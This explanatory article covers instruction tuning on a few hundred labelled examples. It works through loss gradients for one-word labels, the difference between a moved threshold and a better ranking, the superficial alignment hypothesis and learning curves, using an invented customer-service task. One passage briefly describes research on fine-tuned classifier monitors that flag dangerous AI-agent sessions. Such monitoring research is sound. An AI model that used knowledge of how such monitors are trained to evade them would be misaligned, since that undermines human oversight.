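# Instruction tuning on small task-specific datasets: how few examples change a model's judgement, and what the model forgets

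## What it means to train a model's judgement on a few hundred examples

Instruction tuning means further training a language model on written instructions paired with the desired responses. Developers mostly use it on a large scale, to turn a model that only continues text into one that does what a user asks. But someone with a few hundred labelled examples can also use it to change how an existing model judges a single question, such as whether a post breaks a forum's rule or whether an answer is good. A task like this, where the answer is one of a few fixed options, is called a judgement task.

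### Language models, prompts and weights

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. The pieces are tokens: whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. To produce an answer, the program picks a token (often the most probable one), adds it to the end of the text and runs again on the longer text. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of these single steps:

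Pr(x₁, …, xₘ) = Pr(x₁) · Pr(x₂ | x₁) · … · Pr(xₘ | x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)

Each x is a token, and the bar means "given". The model computes these probabilities using numbers called weights, and an "8B" model has about eight billion of them. Pre-training, the first and by far the most expensive stage, runs through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

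A prompt is the text given to the model. For a judgement task, it usually comes from a template, a fixed wording and layout with a slot for the case. One of Xiao and Zhu's templates has a slot for a sentence, followed by a question about whether the sentence is grammatically correct, and ends with the word "Answer:". The model supplies the next token, and the verdict is yes if "Yes" is more probable than "No".

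### Examples in the prompt and examples in the weights

Solved cases can go in the prompt, ahead of the new case, where they are called in-context examples. GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, did well on some tasks with only a few of them. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, points out that "learning" is an unusual word for this, because the model's weights do not change. The examples affect the model's answers only while they are in the prompt.

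The alternative is to train on the examples. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given target responses, and instruction tuning is one use of it. For a prompt x and a target y, the training adjusts the weights to increase log Pr(y | x), summed over all the examples. Xiao and Zhu explain that only the target's tokens count towards this sum, while the prompt's tokens serve as context. When the target is a one-word label, the model is therefore trained to predict only that word.

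Including 300 solved cases of 60 tokens each would add 18,000 tokens to every prompt, whereas a model trained on those cases keeps the change without needing to see them again. But the change also affects prompts that have nothing to do with the task, because the model uses the same weights to judge a forum post, translate French and write code.

### From 62 datasets to one

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), the early landmark of instruction tuning, Wei, Bosma and colleagues had a much broader aim than changing one verdict. They tuned a pre-trained Google model with 137 billion weights to follow instructions in general, and called the result FLAN. They gathered 62 existing text datasets, sorted them into twelve clusters by type of task, and wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review where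 the dataset had asked for a review's sentiment. They capped each dataset at 30,000 examples, and Hanada puts the total at around a million pairs.

Wei and colleagues wanted to know whether the model would do better at tasks absent from the training, so they held out a whole cluster of datasets, grouped by task type, at a time. To test whether FLAN could tell if one sentence follows from another, they trained it on no dataset of that type. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in the prompt. Performance on unseen tasks generally rose as they added clusters to the training, and it was substantially worse when they trained on the same sort of data without the written instructions.

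Wei and colleagues listed the permitted answers at the end of each classification prompt, because a model can say yes in many ways and the probability spreads over all of them. They also found that instruction tuning made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at unseen tasks. One explanation they offer is that learning the forty or so training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity.

Later work used fewer examples but still aimed for a generally useful assistant. LIMA, a project that Hanada describes, tuned a model of 65 billion weights on 1,000 diverse, carefully chosen pairs. Its hypothesis was that pre-training supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and that a little instruction data is enough to make that knowledge usable.

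Google's glossary of generative AI terms describes instruction tuning as typically covering a wide range of tasks, and FLAN's gains depended on that range. Tuning on one small dataset applies the same method to a single question. It succeeds if the model gives better verdicts on new cases of that question, and no one expects the model to become better at following instructions in general. Any other change is a side effect, and quite possibly unwelcome.

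### An invented task with 300 replies

Suppose a shop has 300 replies from its customer-service chatbot, each with the question that prompted it. An experienced member of staff has marked every one yes or no under the heading "Does this reply answer the question asked?" She is strict. A polite, accurate reply that misses the question gets a no, and the shop's existing model lets too many of those through. Here is one complete training record:

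| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Read the question and the reply. Does this reply answer the question asked? Answer yes or no. |
| Case | Question: "Can I return a lamp after 30 days if I have opened the box?" Reply: "All our lamps come with a two-year guarantee, and our shops accept returns seven days a week." |
| Target | no |

The instruction and the case together make the prompt, and the target is the word that training makes more probable. All 300 records have the same instruction and layout, and only the case and the target vary. The instruction doesn't state how strict the staff member is, so the model can learn this only from the targets.

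Real training files look much like this. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company's guide for customers, asks for a file in which each line pairs an example prompt with a correct response, with a minimum of ten lines. (OpenAI is winding this service down. A forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes the company's notice that existing customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027.)

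### The terms of a training run

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. Google Research's *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data* describes LoRA as replacing each weight matrix W (a grid of weights) with W + LR and training only L and R. "Low rank" means that L has few columns and R has few rows. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. An L of 4,096 by 32 and an R of 32 by 4,096 together hold 262,144, one sixty-fourth as many.

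Training on 300 examples can move a model's weights by very different amounts, depending on the learning rate and the number of training steps. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. The number of steps depends on the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each step, and on the number of epochs, which are passes through the training set. A sample job in OpenAI's guide ran for ten epochs with a batch size of one, which would take 3,000 steps on the 300 replies. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) used batches of 64, and at that size one epoch of the 300 replies would take five steps.

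The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce models that give different judgements on some cases, which is a reason to repeat a small experiment with several seeds.

Accuracy alone is a rather crude measure of the result, because a model's verdict comes with a probability. Martin and Roger told their models to answer 1 or 0, and calculated the score by dividing the probability of 1 by the combined probability of 1 and 0. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose the shop tests its model on 100 new replies, of which 60 deserve a yes and 40 a no. That makes 2,400 pairs of one good and one bad reply. If the good reply scores higher in 2,160 of them, the AUC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5. As Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*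 notes, AUC doesn't depend on the threshold the user sets for a yes.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a set of replies an 80 per cent chance of being a yes, about four in five of them deserve a yes. AUC does not measure calibration. A model that gave 0.51 to every good reply and 0.50 to every bad one would have a perfect AUC, even though its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

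Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. The shop's model, for example, might become excellent at judging replies but poor at writing them.

### Why a few hundred labels matter in practice

Organisations already use language models for a great deal of judging. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) describes models as widely adopted judges of other systems' output, but also describes a growing body of work that questions the validity and reliability of their scores. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed teams that build AI agents and found that 52 per cent used a model as a judge and 74 per cent had people check the output. In its case studies, every team with a model judge also used human review.

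In content moderation, language models have replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Their training data included past decisions by human reviewers in appeals. Meta reports that its newer systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people do and find 10 per cent more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) recounts complaints from Meta staff that the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave up. Both accounts could be true, because the systems could make fewer mistakes overall and still make bad ones on hard cases.

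Models also serve as monitors. Martin and Roger describe classifiers that flag sessions in which a user is trying to cause harm or an AI agent is doing something dangerous. Their experiments use LoRA training on a one-token answer, similar in form to the 300-reply task, but their training sets contain thousands or tens of thousands of cases.

Few organisations can get that many labels from people whose judgement they would want to copy. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which deals with a coaching simulator for dental hygiene, notes that experts such as teaching faculty can rarely evaluate all the data that training requires. This shortage is most harmful when the question is partly about values. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) says that expert ratings are still the standard for checking a model's ratings in safety assessment and mental health.

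Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe tuning two small Google models to spot unsafe advertisements, with questions such as "Is this ad clickbait?" A set small enough for experts to relabel quickly is useful here because policies change and new kinds of bad advertisement appear, which in the worst case means retraining on entirely new data. Krause and Chang compared training on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with training on roughly 250 expert labels for a harder task and 400 to 450 for an easier one. They measured agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the model with 3.25 billion weights, using expert labels instead of crowd labels raised kappa from 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the harder one. The model with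 1.8 billion weights scored about the same with either set.

That comparison shows that a few hundred labels can beat a hundred thousand, but it does not isolate the reason. The small sets had better labels, but Krause and Chang had also chosen the most confusable advertisements, and about 40 per cent of the examples were positive, against about 5 per cent in the crowd's data. Even the better model fell well short of the experts' agreement with one another, which was 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder.

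The shop with its 300 replies faces the same uncertainties on a smaller budget. It doesn't know how many labels it needs before the model's verdicts change reliably, or whether the model will learn the staff member's standard or some quirk of the records that happens to fit it. It also doesn't know what the model will lose, since the model uses the same weights for all its other tasks. Most studies of that loss used thousands of training examples, so applying their results to a set of 300 is an extrapolation.

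## How a one-word label changes what the model answers

The shop's training record about the lamp ends in a single word, "no". Suppose that before training, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.88 after that prompt and "no" a probability of 0.12. One training step changes the weights to make "no" more probable there. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so the step also changes its verdicts on replies the staff member never marked, which are the verdicts the shop cares about.

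### One training step

A single number, here called the score, captures which way the model leans:

z = log P(yes) − log P(no)

The logarithms are natural ones. A score of 0 is an even split, and a positive score means yes. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used the same difference to read verdicts from models, with "AI" and "human" as the two answers to the question of who wrote a text. Leaving all other words aside, the probability of a yes is

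p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Supervised fine-tuning lowers a quantity called the loss. For one label, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct word, so it is −log p when the label is yes and −log(1 − p) when the label is no. Let y be 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. When z rises slightly, p rises by p(1 − p) times as much, which makes the slope of the loss p − 1 for a yes label and p for a no label. One expression covers both:

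gradient of the loss in z = p − y

Training moves z in the opposite direction to the gradient, and the size of the gradient sets how hard the label pushes.

| Score z | Probability of yes, p | Label | Loss | Gradient, p − y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | no | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | no | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.12 | no | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.88 | yes | 0.13 | −0.12 |

The lamp reply is the confident error in the top row. Training on it pushes its score about seven times as hard as training on a reply that the model already judges correctly with the same confidence. This is efficient when the label is right. But a wrong label on a reply that the model judged confidently and correctly causes the same large push, so a few careless labels can matter in a set of 300.

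The model has no dial for z. Training can change it only through the weights, and the gradient for a weight w is (p − y) · ∂z/∂w, meaning the size of the error times the sensitivity of the score to that weight. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, one step on case x changes the score of another case x′ by approximately

Δz(x′) ≈ −η (p − y) · Σ ∂z(x)/∂w · ∂z(x′)/∂w

where the sum runs over all the trainable weights. (The optimisers that developers generally use rescale the step for each weight, but the idea is the same.) The sum is large when the same weights affect both scores in the same way. All of the shop's prompts have the same instruction and layout, so the overlap between any two of them is probably large, and a "no" on the lamp reply will lower the scores of most other replies a little. It should lower the scores of other polite replies that miss the question by more. The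 shop wants that extra drop.

There is also a part of the loss that has nothing to do with the verdict. A real model spreads some probability over words other than yes and no, and the full loss for a "no" label is −log(1 − p) − log(P(yes) + P(no)). The second term falls as the model learns to use the two permitted words at all. Laubrock's models put 65 to 76 per cent of their probability on the permitted words if their training had not included the question, and almost 100 per cent if it had, even when the labels were random. (Developers can add further terms that protect the model's other behaviour, but the plain loss has none.)

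With more than two options, the arithmetic is much the same. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, describe a loss that compares the scores of all the candidate answers. Its gradient raises the correct answer's score and lowers the others. They attached a small scoring layer to models from the Qwen3 family and compared it with ordinary training on the letter of the right answer, using LoRA for both. The scoring layer was 2 to 3 points more accurate in the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. Above 3 billion weights there was no significant difference, so a one-word target doesn't seem to be a handicap for larger models. However, their training sets had about 1,100 to 40,000 examples, so applying these results to 300 examples is an extrapolation.

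### A moved threshold and a better ranking

Suppose the shop tests its untrained model on ten replies, five of each label, and gets these scores:

| Label | Scores |
|---|---|
| yes | 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1 |
| no | 2.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 |

Every score is above 0, so the model answers yes to all ten cases and its accuracy is 50 per cent, no better than chance. But the yes-case scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs of one yes-case and one no-case, which gives an AUC of 0.84. Subtracting 1.3 from every score keeps four yes-cases above 0 and moves four no-cases below it, so accuracy rises to 80 per cent. The AUC is still 0.84, because subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change their order.

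No threshold gets above 80 per cent accuracy on these ten cases unless the order of the cases changes. If training also lowered the no-case at 2.2 to 0.9 (before the subtraction), the AUC would rise to 0.96 and accuracy to 90 per cent. Someone who looks only at verdicts would say that the model's judgement had changed after either the subtraction alone or the reordering, but only the reordering makes the model better at telling good replies from bad ones.

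The gradient shows why the threshold tends to move early. At the original scores, the five no labels push the scores down with a total gradient of 3.53, while the five yes labels push them up with 0.69. If all the scores had to move by the same amount, they would fall by about 1.48 before the two gradients cancelled, and the model would then be right on eight of the ten examples.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a list of premises. Half did, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion by one edit. The model answered yes every time, but its scores still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. Subtracting one fitted number, about 2.93, from the scores raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent on types of argument not used in the fitting. They also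 reached 81 per cent without labels by setting the threshold at the median score, because they knew that half the conclusions were valid.

They also put four solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose to about 82 per cent, but the AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so most of the apparent learning from examples was a shift in the decision threshold. These were in-context examples, though, and Villuri and colleagues say that how fine-tuning affects the threshold is still an open question.

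Laubrock's training study partly answers this question. Laubrock trained LoRA adapters for OLMo 2 7B, an open model, on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 German news texts, each with a one-word label for whether a person or an AI wrote it. Each version of the experiment used three seeds. The study measures ranking with d′, a rescaled AUC where 0 is chance and negative values mean the ranking is reversed. On new news texts, models trained only on the conversations had a d′ of −0.30 (an AUC of about 0.42). Models also trained on the news texts with correct labels had a d′ of 4.28 (an AUC above 0.99).

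Models trained on random labels had a d′ of 0.13, close to guessing, but their thresholds varied widely. Laubrock measures the lean towards one answer separately from the ranking, and across the three seeds it ranged from −1.10, a lean towards "AI", to +2.33, a strong lean towards "human". Training on worthless labels can therefore change many verdicts, so a shop that checked only whether its model now answered "no" more often would learn very little about whether training had worked.

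A threshold is one number, and every label helps locate it. Improving a ranking requires learning which features of a reply matter and by how much, and a single label provides little information about any one feature. Laubrock's experiments with in-context examples are consistent with this. Two examples hardly improved the ranking of short chat messages, while sixteen improved it reliably in 8 of 11 model settings. Villuri and colleagues needed only four to set a threshold. The tasks and models differ too much to draw a general rule from these numbers. Neither experiment changed any weights, so finding the number of labels needed for training requires measuring learning curves.

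Changing the threshold does not fix every failure that looks like a threshold problem. When Villuri and colleagues told a larger model, Qwen3-4B, to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, its AUC fell to 0.03 with one ordering of the options. The model ranked nearly every pair of supported and unsupported conclusions in the wrong order, which no threshold can correct. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations* reports a similar split between threshold problems and other failures in models that take speech as input.

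That paper (2026) used recordings of acted emotional speech to compare each model's default choice with a rule fitted to the same answer scores and a classifier that read the model's internal states. For Qwen2-Audio, the fitted rule improved on the default choice by 0.197, and the classifier added only 0.060. For Phi-4-MM, the gains were 0.075 and 0.368, so most of the information that model had about the emotion never reached its answer scores.

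The shop could therefore save some work by first holding back about fifty labels and using them to fit a new threshold on the untrained model. However, the fitted threshold suits only the prompt it came from. When Villuri and colleagues applied theirs to reworded prompts, accuracy ranged from 63 to 83 per cent.

### How little information 300 labels contain

The loss counts only one word per record, the yes/no label, which contains at most one bit of information. So 300 labels contain at most 300 bits, or about 217 if 80 per cent of them are yes. A LoRA adapter of the size described earlier has 262,144 trainable weights for a single matrix. The labels cannot come close to determining all of those, so the result depends heavily on what the model's existing weights make easy to change.

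Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to count how much of this information a model absorbs. The loss on a label, converted to bits, is the length of the message needed to send that label to someone who has the same model. Add up the losses during the first pass through the data, counting each label before the model trains on it. Then subtract what the same number of new labels would cost under the finished model:

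absorbed information = Σ (loss on each label at first sight) − n × (average loss on new cases after training)

Say the shop's model needs an average of 0.8 bits per label during the first pass over its 300 labels, and 0.5 bits per new label at the end. It has then absorbed 300 × 0.8 − 300 × 0.5 = 90 bits. If the labels were random and evenly split, the model could do no better than one bit per label before or after training, so the difference would be zero. The labels would still contain 300 bits, but none of that information would help with a new case.

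Targets that include written reasoning give the model much more information to learn from. The shop's staff member could add a sentence to each verdict, such as "The customer asked about returning an opened lamp, and the reply describes the guarantee." This sentence states which feature decided the case, which the model could learn from a bare "no" only by comparing the record with others. At 30 tokens each, 300 such targets would have 9,000 trained tokens instead of 300, though they wouldn't contain thirty times as much useful information, since much of any sentence is predictable.

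A graded label is an easier addition. If ten people marked each reply and seven said yes, the target could be 0.7, and the gradient would become p − 0.7. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of target on a different problem in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, where they taught twelve models to produce random numbers from a stated distribution. Training on single draws used 1,988 steps and training on the full probabilities used 189, but the results were statistically indistinguishable when both methods were given the same number of steps.

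### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If 300 bits can noticeably improve a model's judgement, most of that judgement must come from somewhere other than the labels. The usual explanation is that pre-training supplies the ability and the labels only elicit it. Xiao and Zhu use a general version of this idea to explain why pre-trained models have made large labelled datasets unnecessary for many tasks.

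The best-known statement of the idea is the "superficial alignment hypothesis" in *LIMA* (2023). Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed that later tuning teaches a model which style and format to use with people. They trained their model, LIMA, on 1,000 examples for 15 epochs and asked crowd workers to compare its answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. The workers rated LIMA's answers as equal or better 43 per cent of the time against GPT-4, then the strongest model available, and 65 per cent of the time against an OpenAI model that, unlike LIMA, was trained with human feedback.

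LIMA's result is striking for 1,000 examples, but it transfers poorly to the shop. Its target responses averaged about 685 tokens, so it trained on about 685,000 tokens, over two thousand times as many as 300 one-word labels would provide. Zhou and colleagues also found that adding more examples helped little unless the prompts became more diverse, and prompts in a dataset about one question have hardly any diversity. Most importantly, they measured whether people liked the answers, not whether a verdict was correct.

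Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) addressed that last weakness in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples, tested them on tasks with right answers, including school mathematics and multi-step questions, and sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as the training set grew. On this evidence, they called the hypothesis an over-simplification at best.

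In their sharpest comparison, Llama-3 8B got 14.7 per cent of the mathematics problems right after training on 1,000 LIMA examples, and 46.5 per cent after training on 1,000 mathematics examples. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers in 84.4 per cent of cases and the mathematics-trained model's in 0.24 per cent. A preference test can evidently reward style so heavily that it misses a threefold difference in accuracy. LIMA's main results came from human raters, who may be less swayed by style, although Zhou and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with the crowd workers about as often as the workers agreed with one another.

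The mathematics result doesn't directly apply to yes/no labels either. The targets in that experiment spelled out a chain of smaller questions and answers, so the model could learn to write out the steps of a problem. A model that must reply with one word can't write out those steps. When Villuri and colleagues let Qwen3-0.6B write out its reasoning, its accuracy rose to 90 per cent, compared with 81 per cent using the best threshold.

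Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute arose because nobody had defined the hypothesis properly. Their version asks for the length, in bits, of the shortest program that brings a given model to a given level of performance. The program can contain a prompt, training data or an adapter, in compressed form. On the same kind of school mathematics, three pre-trained models began with between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent accuracy. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 per cent. (This isn't directly comparable with the shop's 300 bits, which count the labels and leave out the text of the cases.)

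This definition is compatible with the objection from Raghavendra and colleagues, because a short program can reach good performance even if the last few points take far more information. But it also makes the hypothesis a matter of degree, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to say how short a program must be for the change to count as superficial.

Tuning also seems to change more than the final stage of the model, where it turns its internal state into a word, although the term "superficial" suggests otherwise. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B, accuracy was poor. Laubrock combined layers from the original and tuned versions of Apertus, an open 8-billion-weight model. The original had a modest ability to tell AI summaries of textbook chapters from human ones, and replacing only the first 8 of its 32 layers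 with tuned ones eliminated that ability. That tuning was full-scale, with millions of conversations, so a small adapter might act on different layers.

### Which judgements the explanation fits

Laubrock's tests with negated statements are a very clear case of fine-tuning drawing out information a model already has. The original OLMo 2 and Apertus models nearly always answered "False" to sentences such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", but a simple classifier that read their internal states could separate the true sentences from the false ones perfectly. Supervised fine-tuning connected this information to the answers. Afterward, d′, which measures how well the answers distinguish true sentences from false ones, rose from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to the maximum of 4.54 in Apertus. OLMo 2's training set had 939,344 conversations, of which Laubrock's search matched 2,685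 as requests for a true-or-false verdict, so it remains a guess that a few hundred would have the same effect.

The experiment with AI-written news is more ambiguous. Laubrock interprets the result as showing that the model already represented the difference between AI and human writing, and that about 2,000 labels taught it to use that difference. But classifiers that only counted words also separated the two almost perfectly in two of the study's other collections, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. The labels could therefore have taught the model a vocabulary rule instead of drawing on a distinction it already represented. On short chat messages, the same training lowered d′ to −0.58, which fits a rule about news better than a general ability to recognise AI text.

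Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that if a model already has the concept, it should be able to produce its own training labels without being given the correct ones. Their method starts with a few random labels and searches for a complete set in which the model can predict each label from all the others, subject to simple rules, such as that two different answers to a question cannot both be true. They then trained the model on the labels it had produced. This matched training on the correct labels both for judging whether an answer is true (Llama 3 with 70 billion weights) and for judging whether a mathematical solution is correct (Llama 3 with 8 billion). On truthfulness, an 8-billion-weight model did somewhat worse with its own labels than with the correct ones.

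They also built a task that the method was meant to fail. The model had to choose the better of two poems, and the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Without labels the method did no better than guessing, because the model could not have learned this preference in pre-training.

The sun rule might not need many labels, because the model can already recognise the word "sun" and only has to learn that the label depends on it. If there were 1,024 equally plausible rules and each label ruled out half of those remaining, ten labels would identify the right one. In related theoretical work by Donoway and colleagues, a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the underlying rule. A few labels may therefore be enough to teach a model a new judgement, provided that it can already recognise the features involved.

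Labels are much less likely to help when the model cannot already work out the answer. Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of four to six moves on a grid and asked whether an ant would end up at a certain position. The AUC was 0.54 for the model's scores and 0.58 for a classifier that used its internal states. Both are close to chance (0.5), so the model had almost no knowledge of the answer for labels to draw out. It would have to learn to add up the moves from three hundred yes/no labels, which don't show how to do it.

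The shop's question probably contains a mixture. Any recent model can judge to some extent whether a reply answers a question, and the staff member's strictness may be largely a matter of where she sets the threshold. She may also have house rules, such as marking down every reply that just gives a phone number. The model can recognise a phone number, so the rule is easy to express, but if only three of the 300 replies contain one, the labels give little evidence of it. As Donoway and colleagues note, what a model learns about rare inputs adds little to its average performance, so the shop's overall accuracy would be about the same whether or not the model had learned the rule.

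## How many examples it takes

The shop can measure its own learning curve by training the same model on 50, 100 and 200 of its replies, testing each version on the same held-back replies, and checking whether the score is still rising at 200. Other people's curves give a rough idea of what to expect, but many come from old models. The shop also can't tell from a curve alone whether a simpler method would have done as well.

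### Learning curves from 2023 and 2024

One of the clearest early curves for yes/no verdicts comes from film and book recommendations. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TALLRec*, used LoRA to train the language model LLaMA-7B. Each prompt listed up to ten items that a user had liked or disliked, named a new one, and asked whether the user would enjoy it. They trained the model on general instructions first, and then on 16, 64 or 256 of these questions, with five seeds for each result. The scores are AUCs:

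| Training examples | Films: LLaMA-7B | Films: best conventional recommender | Books: LLaMA-7B | Books: best conventional recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.672 | 0.509 | 0.564 | 0.501 |
| 64 | 0.675 | 0.517 | 0.604 | 0.501 |
| 256 | 0.720 | 0.542 | 0.644 | 0.502 |

AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the rise from 16 to 256 examples means the model got better at ranking. On films, it was already 0.17 above guessing with 16 examples and gained only 0.05 more with 256. On books, it started just 0.06 above guessing and gained another 0.08. The book score at 16 examples is the only one of the six that wasn't significantly better than every conventional recommender.

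Those recommenders were an easy target. They learn from patterns in who liked what, and most of them know a film only by its identity number, so 256 examples are far too few for them. Bao and colleagues also report that untuned language models scored close to 0.5, which would mean that 16 examples had taught LLaMA almost everything. That may be too generous. ChatGPT either refused to answer or predicted that the user would like everything, and if the scoring used only those answers, a constant yes gives an AUC of exactly 0.5 whatever the model's probabilities were. (Villuri and colleagues' small Qwen model also answered yes every time, although its scores ranked the cases well.)

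In *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance*, Sakai, Nohejl and colleagues (2024) tested much larger numbers of examples, training two Japanese models with seven billion weights each on anywhere from 1 to 10,000. They used a single seed and QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at low precision to save memory. On four of their five tasks, 10,000 examples gave only marginally better scores than 1,000. These tasks were rating how similar two sentences are, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, finding an answer in a passage, and answering commonsense questions.

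In most learning curves, a model trained on fewer examples also trains for fewer steps, so it may do worse simply because it has trained less. One pass through 100 examples in batches of eight takes 13 steps, while one pass through 1,000 takes 125. To account for this, the researchers also repeated the smaller sets until each model had seen 1,000 examples, counting repeats. On sentence similarity, 100 examples repeated ten times were enough to reach what they considered sufficient accuracy.

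The exception was judging whether a sentence is linguistically acceptable. A model that always says yes is right 83.9 per cent of the time, because that share of the test sentences is acceptable. After training on the full set of 6,919 sentences, one of the two models reached 85.1 per cent and the other 83.4. Sakai and colleagues say the reason is unclear, but they point out that linguists wrote the labels and may judge acceptability differently from the people whose writing fills the web. The shop's strict staff member could cause a similar problem if her standard is far from the usual one.

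Both Japanese models also scored close to chance on the three-way entailment task before training, with 28 and 33 per cent accuracy. A current model would very probably start much higher, so it would have less room to improve from the first hundred examples.

### The value of a good starting model

Gupta, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners*, estimated how many labels earlier instruction tuning can save. They compared the model T5-3B with Tk-Instruct, a version of it tuned on 757 other tasks. They trained a separate model for each of 119 new tasks and scored the answers by their word overlap with the correct ones, on a scale to 100. (For a one-word answer, this just measures whether the word is right.)

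Tk-Instruct averaged 68.3 with 200 examples per task, while T5 needed 1,000 to reach 68.9. The earlier instruction tuning therefore saved roughly 800 labels per task, but its advantage shrank to one point when both models trained on all the data, an average of about 3,150 examples per task.

The earlier tuning seems to have hurt on the thirteen tasks that asked whether a question could be answered. This is awkward for the shop, and the average doesn't show it. Tk-Instruct's best score on these tasks was 75.2, compared with 80.4 for T5. Sakai and colleagues likewise found that plain Llama-2-13B mostly did slightly better than its instruction-tuned version after full training on their English tasks. With a few hundred labels, an instruction-tuned model is still the sensible default. Bao and colleagues found that their general first stage helped with up to 128 examples and mattered less as the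 training set grew.

The training method can also affect how many examples a model needs. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation*, Bohnet and colleagues (2025) tested part-of-speech tagging, the task of naming each word's grammatical class. Full fine-tuning reached competitive accuracy with 16 examples, while LoRA was still improving between 16 and 256.

### Teaching a model to judge answers as correct

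Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, studied a question much closer to the shop's. They had LLaMA-2 and Mistral models answer exam questions, graded the answers as right or wrong, and used LoRA to train the models to predict the grade. Each prompt contained the question and the proposed answer, and the target was one of two fixed labels. A stronger model graded the answers against a key, which made labels easy to produce, so the training sets could range from 200 to about 20,000 examples.

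Training a model on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat simpler ways of judging whether its answers were right, such as asking the untrained model whether its answer was true. Kapoor and colleagues describe 1,000 examples as almost as valuable as 20,000, with smaller gains per example after about 5,000. But performance levelled off at a modest average AUC of about 0.72 across six models. Given one right and one wrong answer, a trained model still rated the wrong one as more likely to be correct more than a quarter of the time.

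They also set aside 2,000 graded answers for temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one fitted number to improve calibration. These extra labels affect the calibration results but not the AUC. Someone with only 1,000 labels would have to hold some back from training for this, though fitting one number takes far fewer than 2,000.

As a check, they swapped the answers in the training data for wrong ones but kept the original grades, so the model could learn only which questions tend to get bad answers. A model trained this way did surprisingly well, although much worse than one trained on the real answers. Similarly, the shop's labels could partly teach its model that questions about returns usually get poor replies, which would raise its test score without making it better at judging any particular reply.

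### What the tuned model has to beat

A rising curve shows that the model is learning, but the shop also wants to know whether training is the best use of its labels. Its existing model may already be decent at the job. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) describes pre-trained models as effective at this kind of decision before any tuning.

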